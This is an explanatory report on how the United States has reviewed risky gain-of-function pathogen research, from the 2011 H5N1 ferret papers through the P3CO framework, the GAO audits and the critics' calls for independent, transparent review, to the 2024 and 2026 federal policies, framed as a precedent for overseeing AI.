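# Calls for independent review of enhanced pandemic pathogen research, and their use as a model for AI oversight

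## How the United States came to review risky pathogen experiments in secret, 2011 to 2019

From December 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required a special review before it would fund a small class of experiments, those that could produce a pathogen able to start a pandemic. HHS did not publish the review panel's members or how they reached their conclusions, and a group of scientists around Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected. People who work on AI governance study the dispute because frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) raises a similar problem. A disaster may be unlikely but very large, and the people who know most about the risk are often those doing or funding the work.

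The experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Natural mutations constantly do the same, and the term covers a broad area of biology, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The dispute is about the small part of this research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Supporters of that work argue that viruses keep changing anyway, so it is better to learn in advance which changes matter and prepare vaccines and surveillance for them. Opponents answer that safer methods could yield much of the same knowledge, and that a single accident or deliberate misuse could harm people worldwide who never agreed to the risk.

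### Two bird flu papers

The argument over risky pathogen experiments became public in late 2011 because of work on H5N1 avian influenza. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Two research groups altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to model human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam.

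The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that can only advise, what should happen to the two papers. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the board first recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish them only after removing details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed its position and supported publishing revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

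The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds most federal biomedical research, had both requested and paid for these experiments. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that an expert panel NIH convened in 2006 called for experiments on how bird flu might come to spread between people, and that NIH then commissioned several, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. It is not improper for a funding agency to commission research, but the agency best placed to stop this work had also wanted the results.

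The H5N1 papers were a clear case of dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. In March 2012 the government adopted a policy for such research, listing 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect that called for extra scrutiny. The policy would have covered the ferret studies if it had existed earlier. But, as Epstein points out, it set no higher standard for work that might start a pandemic than for work with far smaller consequences. In February 2013 HHS issued a second set of rules for certain H5N1 experiments, which added a review above the level of the funding agency, partly to reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Every later US policy on the subject kept that basic design.

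### The pause and the new rules

Influenza researchers had meanwhile stopped the disputed work voluntarily. They announced a 60-day pause, but it lasted about a year. A longer halt came in 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories that were unrelated to gain-of-function research. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, and forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a cold room. Such mistakes in the government's best laboratories made an accident with an engineered flu virus easy to imagine. One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, called for curtailing the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been assessed quantitatively and objectively. Another, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work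 was safe and essential, and that its results were too hard to foresee for anyone to weigh its risks and benefits accurately.

On October 17, 2014, the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

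The long deliberation that followed included two international symposia, a commissioned risk-benefit analysis and, in May 2016, recommendations from the NSABB. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later stressed that every step had been open to the public. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned the results into guidance for all federal departments. *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) encouraged departments to place the review in offices that do not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the work. It also asked for public transparency about funded projects "to the maximum extent possible". Neither recommendation was binding. A department that set up a review consistent with the guidance could lift the pause for itself. HHS did so in December 2017 with what became known as the P3CO framework, for "potential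 pandemic pathogen care and oversight", but no other department ever adopted such a framework.

### One proposal, step by step

A university laboratory that wanted to find out what would let a bird flu virus spread between mammals would most likely apply for a grant from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). This NIH institute referred every proposal that HHS reviewed up to September 2022.

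An application must first pass the ordinary review for scientific merit. A NIAID program officer then checks whether it might fall under the framework and, if so, passes it to a committee inside the institute, which decides whether to refer it to HHS. The committee applies a definition from HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). A potential pandemic pathogen must be "likely highly transmissible" and probably capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread in human populations". It must also be "likely highly virulent" and probably able to cause significant illness, death or both in people. An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) is one that results from increasing the transmissibility or virulence of some pathogen. The starting pathogen can be harmless to people, because the definition depends on the expected product. If NIAID reasonably anticipates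 that the project will create, transfer or use an ePPP, it must refer the proposal.

Some work never reaches this review. Pathogens found in nature do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are. Neither do those that scientists modify during surveillance, such as sampling and sequencing, or while developing and producing vaccines. The NSABB had offered surveillance and vaccine work as examples of what would *generally* not need review, but insisted that any study producing a pathogen with both dangerous properties should get one. OSTP and HHS turned the examples into flat exemptions, so a project could be exempt because of its purpose, whatever it produced. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a response to a later proposal to remove the exemptions, makes a serious case for them. It argues that surveillance and vaccine development are of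 little use if they come late, and that even a fast additional review would slow them.

Our bird flu proposal is neither, so NIAID refers it to a review panel coordinated by ASPR, the HHS preparedness office. The framework calls for the panel to include the funding agency's perspective and expertise in laboratory science, biosafety and biosecurity, drugs and vaccines, law, ethics, biodefense, public health, and the rules on select agents (hazardous pathogens and toxins on a list the government regulates). The panel's chair picks the members, and the assistant secretary who heads ASPR confirms them. The chair told GAO that the group consisted of HHS officials, who work for the same department as the people who want to fund the grant.

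The panel weighs eight criteria. Independent experts must have found the science sound, and the expected pathogen must be a credible source of a future human pandemic. Epstein calls this second condition the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a pathogen that would never arise outside the laboratory creates a danger without protecting against a natural one. The benefits to society must justify the risks, and there must be no safer method that would answer the same question equally well. The laboratory must be able to do the work safely and respond to accidents. The remaining criteria concern responsible communication of the results, funding that allows continuing oversight, and ethics.

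The panel can then advise that the research is acceptable for HHS funding, that it is not, or that it is acceptable if the researchers change certain experiments or take extra precautions. Epstein notes that OSTP had listed principles to satisfy, while HHS listed criteria to "consider," which might let reviewers trade one criterion off against another. But the framework prescribes a negative recommendation for research that does not meet all eight criteria, which is evidence against that reading.

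NIAID makes the final decision, though the sources disagree on this point. Epstein describes a department's disapproval under the 2017 guidance as a veto, while GAO calls the panel's advice nonbinding. The framework's wording supports GAO's reading, since it requires the funding agency only to consider the recommendations before making "a funding decision". HHS officials also told GAO that, according to the National Security Council, only the funding agency had authority to award money or attach conditions.

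If NIAID funds the project, it reports the decision to HHS and OSTP, and a description appears in NIH's public grants database. The public does not learn who reviewed the proposal, how the panel estimated the risks, or whether anyone on it dissented. If NIAID turns the project down, the public does not learn that anyone proposed it.

### The approvals of 2018

The first two cases went more or less this way. When the pause ended, Fouchier said he hoped to resubmit his bird flu proposals, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. In 2018 the HHS panel approved one project from his laboratory and one from Kawaoka's, the two groups whose papers had started the controversy. HHS did not announce the approvals, and the public learned of them from a *Science* story of February 8, 2019, which KFF's *Controversial experiments that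 could make bird flu more risky poised to resume* excerpted the same day.

NIH (2019) confirmed the approvals on March 5 in a statement by Collins, who said the awards incorporated the panel's suggestions. HHS and NIH publicized the two projects but kept the risk reviews secret, according to a later *Science* report excerpted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, argued that this secrecy was inconsistent with OSTP's guidance. The guidance is less clear than that, because it asked for transparency "regarding funded projects", and HHS could fairly say that a project in a public database is no longer hidden. It did not expressly ask for the reviewers' names or reasoning, which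 the critics most wanted to see.

Collins defended the secrecy, writing that confidentiality allowed candid criticism of individual proposals. In WHYY's *How much should the public be told about research into risky viruses?*, from January 2020, Carrie Wolinetz of NIH explained that federal rules protect discussions held before an award. The same article mentioned the fear that rivals might steal an unfunded idea, and the awkwardness of publicizing an experiment that reviewers had found too alarming to fund. HHS was reviewing a third proposal at the time and would not describe it even in general terms. The two scientists whose work had passed review were more open to disclosure. Kawaoka agreed that NIH should disclose the review process, with allowance for security, and Fouchier did not object to the public seeing a "coarse outline" of his plans.

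Most of these reasons concern the contents of a proposal. They do much less to explain why the panel was anonymous, when NIH publishes the names of its ordinary grant reviewers. HHS later gave GAO a better reason, which was that agency staff had been threatened over their perceived role in gain-of-function research.

### Too few projects, and a panel nobody could see

By September 2022 HHS had reviewed three proposals under the framework. The third was also on influenza. The panel found the work acceptable with added precautions, and NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve ePPPs. Epstein counts a fourth proposal, from 2024, which was not approved. Four reviews in seven years surprised people who had helped write the policy.

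GAO's January 2023 audit helps to explain the number. The auditors used five tests they had developed for fields where accidents are rare but far-reaching, such as nuclear safety: whether the overseer can perform reviews, is transparent, has technical expertise, is independent and has the authority to enforce. They found clear shortcomings in the ability to perform reviews and in transparency.

The panel could review only the research that a funding agency sent it. Agencies were supposed to send research that was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an ePPP, but HHS had never set a standard for what that meant. One expert told GAO that some readers might take the phrase to mean that an ePPP was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. HHS and CDC officials conceded that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although NIAID had written its own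 guidance on how to apply them, which advised erring on the side of inclusion.

No one knows how many projects escaped review. In a survey Epstein cites, biosafety professionals reported in 63 of 361 responses that their institutions did research that might generate ePPPs. Some may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the term, so the figure is weak evidence that many projects were missed, but it is still hard to reconcile with less than one review a year. The best-known disputed case is an NIH grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH judged that the framework did not cover the work, but required the researchers to stop and report back if their altered viruses grew much better than the original. Epstein thinks others may disagree with that judgment, but that the framework's language was subjective enough to leave NIH free to make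 it. The framework did not cover privately funded research.

HHS also failed to disclose the qualifications of the panel's members or how they applied the eight criteria, and GAO's auditors could not tell whether the panel had the expertise it needed. GAO accepted that some information was sensitive but recommended that HHS publish the rest, including the panel's composition and expertise, which would not require naming anyone who had received threats.

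The faults needed separate fixes. Publishing the panel's roster would not have brought it more proposals, and defining "reasonably anticipated" more precisely would have sent more proposals into a process that outsiders still could not check. The faults also made each other worse. NIAID's decisions not to refer a project were as secret as the panel's deliberations, so nobody outside could tell whether three reviews in five years reflected careful screening or a failure to catch projects that needed review. GAO asked HHS to define the phrase and make the process more transparent. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and in March 2025 GAO still listed both recommendations as open.

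## The call for open and conflict-free review, 2020 to 2023

In January 2020 Inglesby and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called for HHS to have different people decide on the experiments and to explain the decisions in public. They did not ask the government to ban the experiments or to take the decisions away from HHS.

### The demands of 2020

Inglesby and Lipsitch began by calling for HHS to publish who the reviewers were, because outsiders could not otherwise check that the panel had the range of expertise promised in the framework.

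They also wanted a majority of the experts to be free of institutional conflicts of interest, which they defined broadly to include working for the funding agency, its parent department or a sister agency. For an NIH grant, everyone employed by HHS would have a conflict, so most of the panel would have had to come from elsewhere, and they suggested universities and nonprofits. They did not ask for a fully independent panel. Full independence, they wrote, "may not be practical in this setting", and the rules called for the funding agency's perspective. Inglesby went slightly further in a talk to the NSABB the day after the paper appeared. In his slides, *Perspectives on Transparency and Security Regarding Enhanced PPP Research* (Inglesby, 2020), he wrote that the review would "ideally" include scientists from outside government with no stake in the research.

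The next demand was that HHS publish its assessment of the risks and benefits, including any dissenting views, before paying for any experiment of this kind, and that it do so immediately for the two bird flu projects it had already approved. In his slides, Inglesby also proposed giving the public a chance to comment before HHS released the money.

NIH does not publish its reviews of ordinary grant proposals, so HHS could say that it was following normal practice. Inglesby and Lipsitch answered that ordinary review decides which projects get funded. If reviewers choose the wrong project, the loss is what a better one would have found, and it is reasonable to let researchers keep their ideas private. A mistake about an engineered flu virus could kill people with no connection to the grant, and their safety should count for more than a laboratory's trade secrets. HHS could still withhold details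 that would hurt the researchers' competitive position, as long as outsiders could follow the decision. Inglesby and Lipsitch did not say what HHS should withhold from these assessments for security reasons, which is surprising because they worried so much about the publication of results.

Two further demands concerned who should approve the research. The first was that state or local public health authorities approve it. Boston's health commission already had to approve a local laboratory with the highest level of containment before it could begin work at that level, although an accident there would mainly threaten the staff and their immediate contacts. An easily spread virus could start an epidemic in the surrounding city, so local authorities have an even stronger claim to be asked. The second demand was that the NIH director or the HHS secretary sign off on the research. NIH already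 required its director to approve experiments that deliberately make a microbe resistant to a drug, if the resistance could make the disease harder to control. By contrast, it was unclear at what level of government officials approved work that might start a pandemic.

Inglesby and Lipsitch also wanted a plan for publishing the results. HHS's framework mentioned "responsible communication" without explaining it. NIH expects the researchers it funds to publish openly, and once a genetic sequence is public, laboratories anywhere can try to rebuild the virus, including laboratories that HHS would never have approved. Journals may also require authors to share their materials. Classifying the work would avoid this, but other countries might then suspect its purpose. Inglesby and Lipsitch did not resolve this dilemma, but they asked HHS to explain its plan before approving anything more, and to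 presume against sharing the pathogens or the reagents for making them.

For experiments without federal money, the two authors proposed only best-practice guidance. Under it, private funders would set up similar open reviews, and journals would refuse to consider a paper without one.

### What the critics added

The NSABB began reconsidering the rules in January 2020, but the pandemic interrupted it, and the government gave it a new, broader assignment in February 2022. That July, 34 people sent recommendations to the White House, NIH and the board, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Group of Scientists, Public Health Experts, Policy Researchers Propose Strengthening* (2022). They signed as individuals, although the Federation of American Scientists announced its support in *FAS Joins Over 30 Biosecurity Leaders Supporting Proposed Recommendations*.

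In September five of them (Inglesby, Lipsitch, David Relman of Stanford, and Anita Cicero and Jaspreet Pannu of Johns Hopkins) wrote to the NSABB about its first draft. Their letter, published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as *Response to the NSABB Document "Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations"* (2022), listed the July demands that the board had not met. Several of these demands went beyond the 2020 paper.

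Under the new proposal, anyone whose agency was funding the research or taking part in it should withdraw from the decision. The new rule was stricter than the 2020 proposal, which had allowed a minority of reviewers to have such ties, but it was also narrower because it mentioned only the reviewer's own agency. Read literally, it would stop an NIH official from judging an NIH grant but let a CDC official vote, even though both agencies belong to the same department.

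Another proposal was disclosure modeled on Registered Reports, a format for journal articles. Reviewers judge a study's question and methods before the researchers collect their data, and the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever it finds. Reviewers later check that the researchers followed the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains that they do not reconsider the methods at this stage. The format is meant to keep results from swaying reviewers. The critics had a different concern but borrowed the timing, so that the public would see the risk-benefit assessment and any dissents before the experiments began. In 2020 they had wanted publication before HHS awarded any money. The later version would let HHS keep a proposal confidential until the award, which meant bringing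 the public in after the main decision.

The signers also wanted the rules to cover research without federal funding, since a virus is equally dangerous whoever funds the research. In October 2023 they described two ways this might work in *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues), a reply to an OSTP consultation. The government could write binding regulations, as it has for research on human subjects. Or it could copy NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, which an institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow in all such research, including privately funded projects. They preferred regulation because they thought DURC and ePPP research could do far more harm than recombinant DNA research.

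The critics used the word "independent" more freely over time, but they kept the decision inside the government. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) called for an "independent, government-led" assessment in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*. They wanted the government to bring in outside experts, exclude anyone whose agency had a stake, and publish the reviewers' names, the content of the review, and any dissents and recusals. They also wanted a way to review experiments that scientists think of after receiving a grant, which the 2017 rules did not provide. The 2023 reply refers to a "USG [US government] independent review committee" but does not specify its members or which office would run it. Its five lead authors and 22 further signers wrote "in their individual capacities".

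Calls for a separate institution came mostly from other people. The New York Times reported that Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University who later signed the 2023 reply, wanted the White House to create an independent oversight agency (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). Kenneth Wickiser of Columbia University told the NSABB that a national board should evaluate gain-of-function experiments regardless of who funded them. The NSABB's chair, Gerald Parker, later helped write the proposal *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025).

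### What the NSABB accepted

On January 27, 2023, the NSABB voted unanimously for the 13 recommendations in its draft *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023), with changes that an NIH official said would not alter their intent. The recommendations gave critics much of what they wanted on which research needs review, but much less on the openness and independence of that review.

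The board's largest proposed change was to broaden the definition of the pathogens covered. The 2017 rules required both high transmissibility and high virulence, so they might have missed an experiment expected to produce a virus like the one behind COVID-19, which killed fewer than 1 percent of the people it infected. The board recommended covering pathogens that were moderately or highly transmissible, moderately or highly virulent, or both, if they were also likely to pose a severe threat to public health or national security. It also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, and giving researchers and their institutions a formal role in identifying risky projects.

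The day before the vote, the same five critics used the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document "Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework"* (2023) to object to the draft's "severe threat" condition. They feared that a program manager would judge the severity of the threat at the start, when the department's reviewers were supposed to judge it at the end. By October they had accepted the condition, and wrote that it ensured the rules would cover only work with significant risk. They also complained that the draft still did not specify who decides which proposals go to the department, and when. This problem was more basic, because a better review panel would not help with a project that never reached it.

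The board's position on private funding was less clear. In the summary of its report, it called for equivalent oversight of all relevant research in the United States, regardless of who funds it. But the full recommendation refers to research at institutions "supported by federal funding agencies", which would exclude a company that takes no federal money. This may be why the critics still listed private research among the gaps. At the meeting, the ethicist Alex John London, a board member, proposed stating plainly that the policy should cover all domestic research. Parker told reporters afterwards that this would be "a hard one to solve", and board members expected it to require legislation.

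On openness, the board asked the government to publish "a summary of key determinants" behind its funding decisions. None of the 13 recommendations requires the government to name reviewers, publish the assessment before work begins or include dissents, and none asks for recusal, state approval or a senior official's signature. The board also found that the HHS panel "appears to have the appropriate expertise", in the same month that GAO's auditors reported they could not tell whether it did. According to the NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), participants noted that some members of the public "inaccurately thought decisions are made in secret". They attributed this belief to HHS announcing decisions afterwards and keeping names out of the public records, but both practices seem to support the belief.

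### The case against stricter review

Scientists disagreed over these proposals, sometimes within the same institution. A week before the vote, the American Society for Microbiology, the main professional body for microbiologists, welcomed the board's work in *ASM Commends NSABB's Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework* (2023). Gigi Gronvall, a senior scientist at Inglesby's center, spoke against the wider definition. The broadest opposition came from more than 150 virologists, who published their case the day before the meeting.

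The virologists Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues argued in *Virology under the Microscope* (2023) that the few experiments able to increase pandemic potential already faced "stringent oversight" from university biosafety committees, federal funders and most scientific publishers. Carrie Wolinetz, a consultant who had previously overseen science policy at NIH, made a similar point to a Senate committee, testifying that the American system was arguably the most rigorous in the world (*Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, 2024).

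HHS may be strict with the projects it receives, but that does not show that the system catches the projects it should. Critics replied that HHS had received only three projects since the framework began. Over the same period, scientists had done experiments on mpox virus and recombinant SARS-CoV-2 that some experts considered ePPP work, though those experts could be wrong about particular cases. HHS had reviewed none of these experiments.

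Widening the rules also led to complaints that their limits were unclear. Gronvall thought that "reasonably anticipated" transmissibility was too subjective a standard, and that the kind of research behind the Ebola vaccine might fall under it. Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, said that it is difficult to predict how a virus will spread among people. Inglesby and colleagues agreed and suggested some working presumptions. Selecting a dangerous flu virus for greater spread in ferrets would normally need review. Adapting the MERS virus to mice in order to test drugs would not, unless the researchers were also selecting for airborne transmission. Pannu and colleagues argued that the uncertainty called for more caution, because even a modest increase in transmissibility can be disastrous and nobody can predict its size. They noted that in each of the past four influenza pandemics,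 an infected person passed the virus to fewer than two others on average. The presumptions help with the clear cases. For the rest, the critics accepted OSTP's suggestion that an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if it has a "non-trivial likelihood", though the meaning of that phrase is also open to dispute.

Many virologists worried most about delay. Felicia Goodrum told the board that more oversight could slow or prevent research, especially by young scientists, and Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University warned of delays to new antiviral drugs. Inglesby and colleagues answered that the rules would affect only a very small part of virology. They added that society already restricts research for much smaller reasons, such as sparing animals pain or protecting participants in a small study from stigma, and that an accident could provoke far harsher restrictions than the ones they proposed.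 They acknowledged reports that recent reviews had been quite slow and said the remedy was more staff and money, though they did not control the budget. Gronvall doubted that the government had the technical capacity for the extra work.

The exemptions for vaccines and surveillance raised the same problem more sharply. Lakdawala said that the people tracking H5N1 were already overstretched. Mark Denison, a virologist on the board, voted for the recommendations but worried that they might hold back the testing of antibody treatments. The critics replied that ending an exemption would not forbid any research. They said that a project's value for vaccines would count in its favor during review, and that the government could quickly approve routine steps, such as growing the fast-multiplying virus strains used to make flu vaccine, and treat those approvals as precedents. They also argued that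 a blanket exemption would give researchers a reason to exaggerate their work's relevance to vaccines. The board took a middle course and recommended an urgent review track for research critical to public health or national security.

Wolinetz repeated the explanation for secrecy that she had given for NIH in 2020, that proposals are confidential before an award. She added that reviewing them this early lets the government refuse a project or attach conditions. Even federal advisory committees, which normally meet in public, discuss funding in closed session. Wolinetz called this lack of transparency a major weakness of the framework. The 2020 answer to the confidentiality argument was that public safety matters more. The version based on Registered Reports answers it better, because HHS could publish its assessment after making the award and before the laboratory starts work. Neither version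 addresses the threats against agency staff that HHS had described to GAO, which are a reason to withhold names but not the assessment.

The deepest disagreement was about the value of the experiments. Goodrum and colleagues credited gain-of-function work with showing that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals and, years before COVID-19, that bat coronaviruses threatened people. They thought the benefits of such research often far outweighed its "theoretical risks". Wolinetz told the senators that there was very little evidence of pathogens escaping from laboratories and causing outbreaks, and that it was easy to forget the risk of *not* doing the research. Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, replied that the risky experiments had fewer benefits than the virologists implied.

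Inglesby and colleagues proposed a test for claimed benefits. Under the HHS framework, reviewers already asked whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. Inglesby and colleagues wanted them to also ask how much the same money and effort would improve public health if spent on safer work, even work that answered a different question. If a ferret experiment costs a million dollars, its benefit is only what it adds beyond the best safer use of that money. They thought some famous experiments did badly by this standard. Researchers had already used a safer method to identify every mutation that the H5N1 studies singled out as important for transmission. Scientists who rebuilt the 1918 pandemic virus had called the benefits "obvious and manifold", but the critics traced each one to the virus's genetic sequence or to existing knowledge, not to having the live virus.

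A virologist could object that a list of mutations does not prove that the virus can make the jump. Under the test, that proof counts only if it leads to better protection for people. Wolinetz also pointed out that nobody knows in advance what research will yield, which makes any such comparison unreliable. Critics answered that safer research produces surprises too. That answer works if both kinds of research are about equally likely to produce useful surprises, which the critics did not show. Reviewers would also have the difficult task of estimating the value of studies that nobody had proposed. Officials at an agency that wanted the original experiment would have a reason to estimate that value low.

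## What the government built, 2024 to 2026

The NSABB's recommendations took more than 15 months to become policy. On May 6, 2024, the White House issued a single set of rules for all federally funded life-science research, replacing the separate rules for DURC and ePPPs. Category 1, DURC, covered many more pathogens and toxins than the 15 on the 2012 list. Category 2 was research likely to create or use an ePPP. The definition of an ePPP also widened, so that a pathogen could now count if it would probably cause moderate disease.

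Universities assessed proposals first, and the funding agency checked them. Category 2 work then went to a department-level review panel, much as under P3CO, and a senior official had to approve it. The White House's example of work that would get this scrutiny was scientists repeatedly infecting human cells in dishes so that a pathogen evolves better ways to enter them (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

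Inglesby called the policy "a big and important step forward". Lipsitch gave it an A minus, but was disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about the research under review. The policy kept the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development, which the NSABB had wanted to end, and it created no independent agency. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the policy as narrower than a proposal from the year before. Anice Lowen, an influenza virologist who co-wrote the virologists' 2023 defense of their field, called the wider scope "reasonable" and was relieved that the government had not added a new review body.

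### The order that replaced it

The 2024 rules were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace them. Until it did, agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In a June 2025 notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended support for such work by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest.

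Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought its wording was vague enough to stop useful, low-risk studies. In July 2025, the Association of American Medical Colleges and 39 other organizations wrote to NIH's director about how agencies were carrying out the order, Herrin reported in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*.

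OSTP missed its September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came more than ten months late. In the meantime, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS told other federal bodies how many higher-risk projects it had and how it limited the dangers, but did not tell the public. HHS had still not acted on GAO's 2023 advice to disclose the makeup of its review panel.

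### A ban with a border to police

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and for life-science research involving countries or institutions of concern.

Research is DGOF if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

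- making a biological agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine
- creating resistance to treatment or helping the agent avoid detection
- making the agent more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. There is no list of pathogens. Almost any microbe that can harm a person, animal or plant counts as a biological agent, so which research is covered depends largely on how officials interpret the second condition.

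Research that *could potentially* lead to one of these outcomes, with the same possible consequences, is "potential DGOF". An agency may fund it after review by the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single panel for the whole government. The policy defines having "the potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood", the wording the critics had accepted in 2023. It doesn't define "substantial risk", so the panel will have to decide when a non-trivial chance becomes a substantial one.

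Under P3CO, the HHS panel could accept a very dangerous experiment, such as making bird flu spread between ferrets, if it thought the benefits justified the risks. The 2026 policy treats that spread as a forbidden outcome and makes the proposal ineligible if the consequences could be serious, however much scientists might learn.

A footnote to the definition makes the ban less absolute, though. It allows for research that helps develop medical countermeasures, whose benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. It does not specify who weighs them, or whether a large enough benefit takes a project out of the banned category. The ITPRB also receives a full assessment of risks and benefits, but it will write its own review criteria, so it could weigh benefits much as the HHS panel did, or hardly at all.

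### A proposal under the new rules

Suppose a university laboratory wants to alter a surface protein of a bird flu virus to learn which parts antibodies recognize. One of the changes might make the virus spread more easily, even though the laboratory does not intend that.

The lead researcher must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to that decision in writing. If it may be either, the researcher and the university's institutional review entity do an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying. The entity has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest with the research under review. The policy encourages universities to include local residents among the members, which is the closest the policy comes to the local approval critics demanded. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate.

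The funding agency then checks the attestations in the proposals it is considering and looks for risky work that researchers and universities have missed. If a project is a serious candidate for funding, the university must supply a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place, and proposing better containment for a more dangerous virus is not enough.

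The ITPRB reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the agency then decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the university checks at least once a year that the laboratory is following the plan. If the altered virus unexpectedly looks like DGOF, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The critics had asked in 2022 for a way to handle changes after an award.

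Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. Award terms must also make compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions, so violators could face claims for damages under the federal law against defrauding the government.

An expedited review takes 30 days or less. After consulting the director of OSTP and the president's national security adviser, the head of an agency can request one for work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. Before the panel sees the work, the agency that wants it must also judge that the potential benefits exceed the risks.

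### How independent is the panel?

The funding agencies set up the ITPRB. Its members are "officials and subject matter experts", and the policy does not require a majority from outside government. The panel must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not define a conflict, so it is unclear whether an HHS employee could vote on an NIH grant. The panel will draft a charter, which could settle this, but the Executive Office of the President has final clearance over the agencies' implementation plans.

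Even so, a government-wide panel is an improvement on one made up of HHS officials, because someone from the Department of Agriculture has less reason than someone from HHS to want an NIH grant approved. The ITPRB may also audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. In these, researchers state that their work is not potential DGOF. Such audits would have helped with P3CO's referral problem, because they can show how often researchers and agencies miss potential DGOF work. But the policy doesn't require the ITPRB to carry out any.

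HHS officials call the panel "public-facing" on ASPR's web page about the policy, which is also titled *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy itself requires one public report a year on the panel's recommendations, with sensitive information left out. It does not expressly require anyone to publish the members' names, and it does not require the panel to explain a decision before the experiment begins. The public could therefore learn of a project many months after it started.

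| What the critics wanted | 2017 (P3CO) | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public names of reviewers | No | Not required | Panel must provide names, but publication is not expressly required |
| Reviewers without conflicts of interest | Panel of HHS officials | Review within the funding department | Members confirm they have none, but the policy does not define a conflict |
| Assessment and dissents published before work starts | No | No | No, only a yearly report on recommendations |
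| Approval by a senior official | Level not specified | Yes, for Category 2 | Level not specified |
| Approval by state or local health authorities | No | No | No |
| No blanket exemption for surveillance and vaccine work | Exempt | Exempt | No blanket exemption |
| Coverage of research without federal money | No | Institutions with federal life-science funding should apply similar oversight | Those institutions must identify and report it, but the funding ban does not reach it |

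The 2026 policy makes its biggest changes to which research the government will refuse to fund. It changes much less about openness, the issue Inglesby and Lipsitch started with in 2020.

### Mixed reviews and missed deadlines

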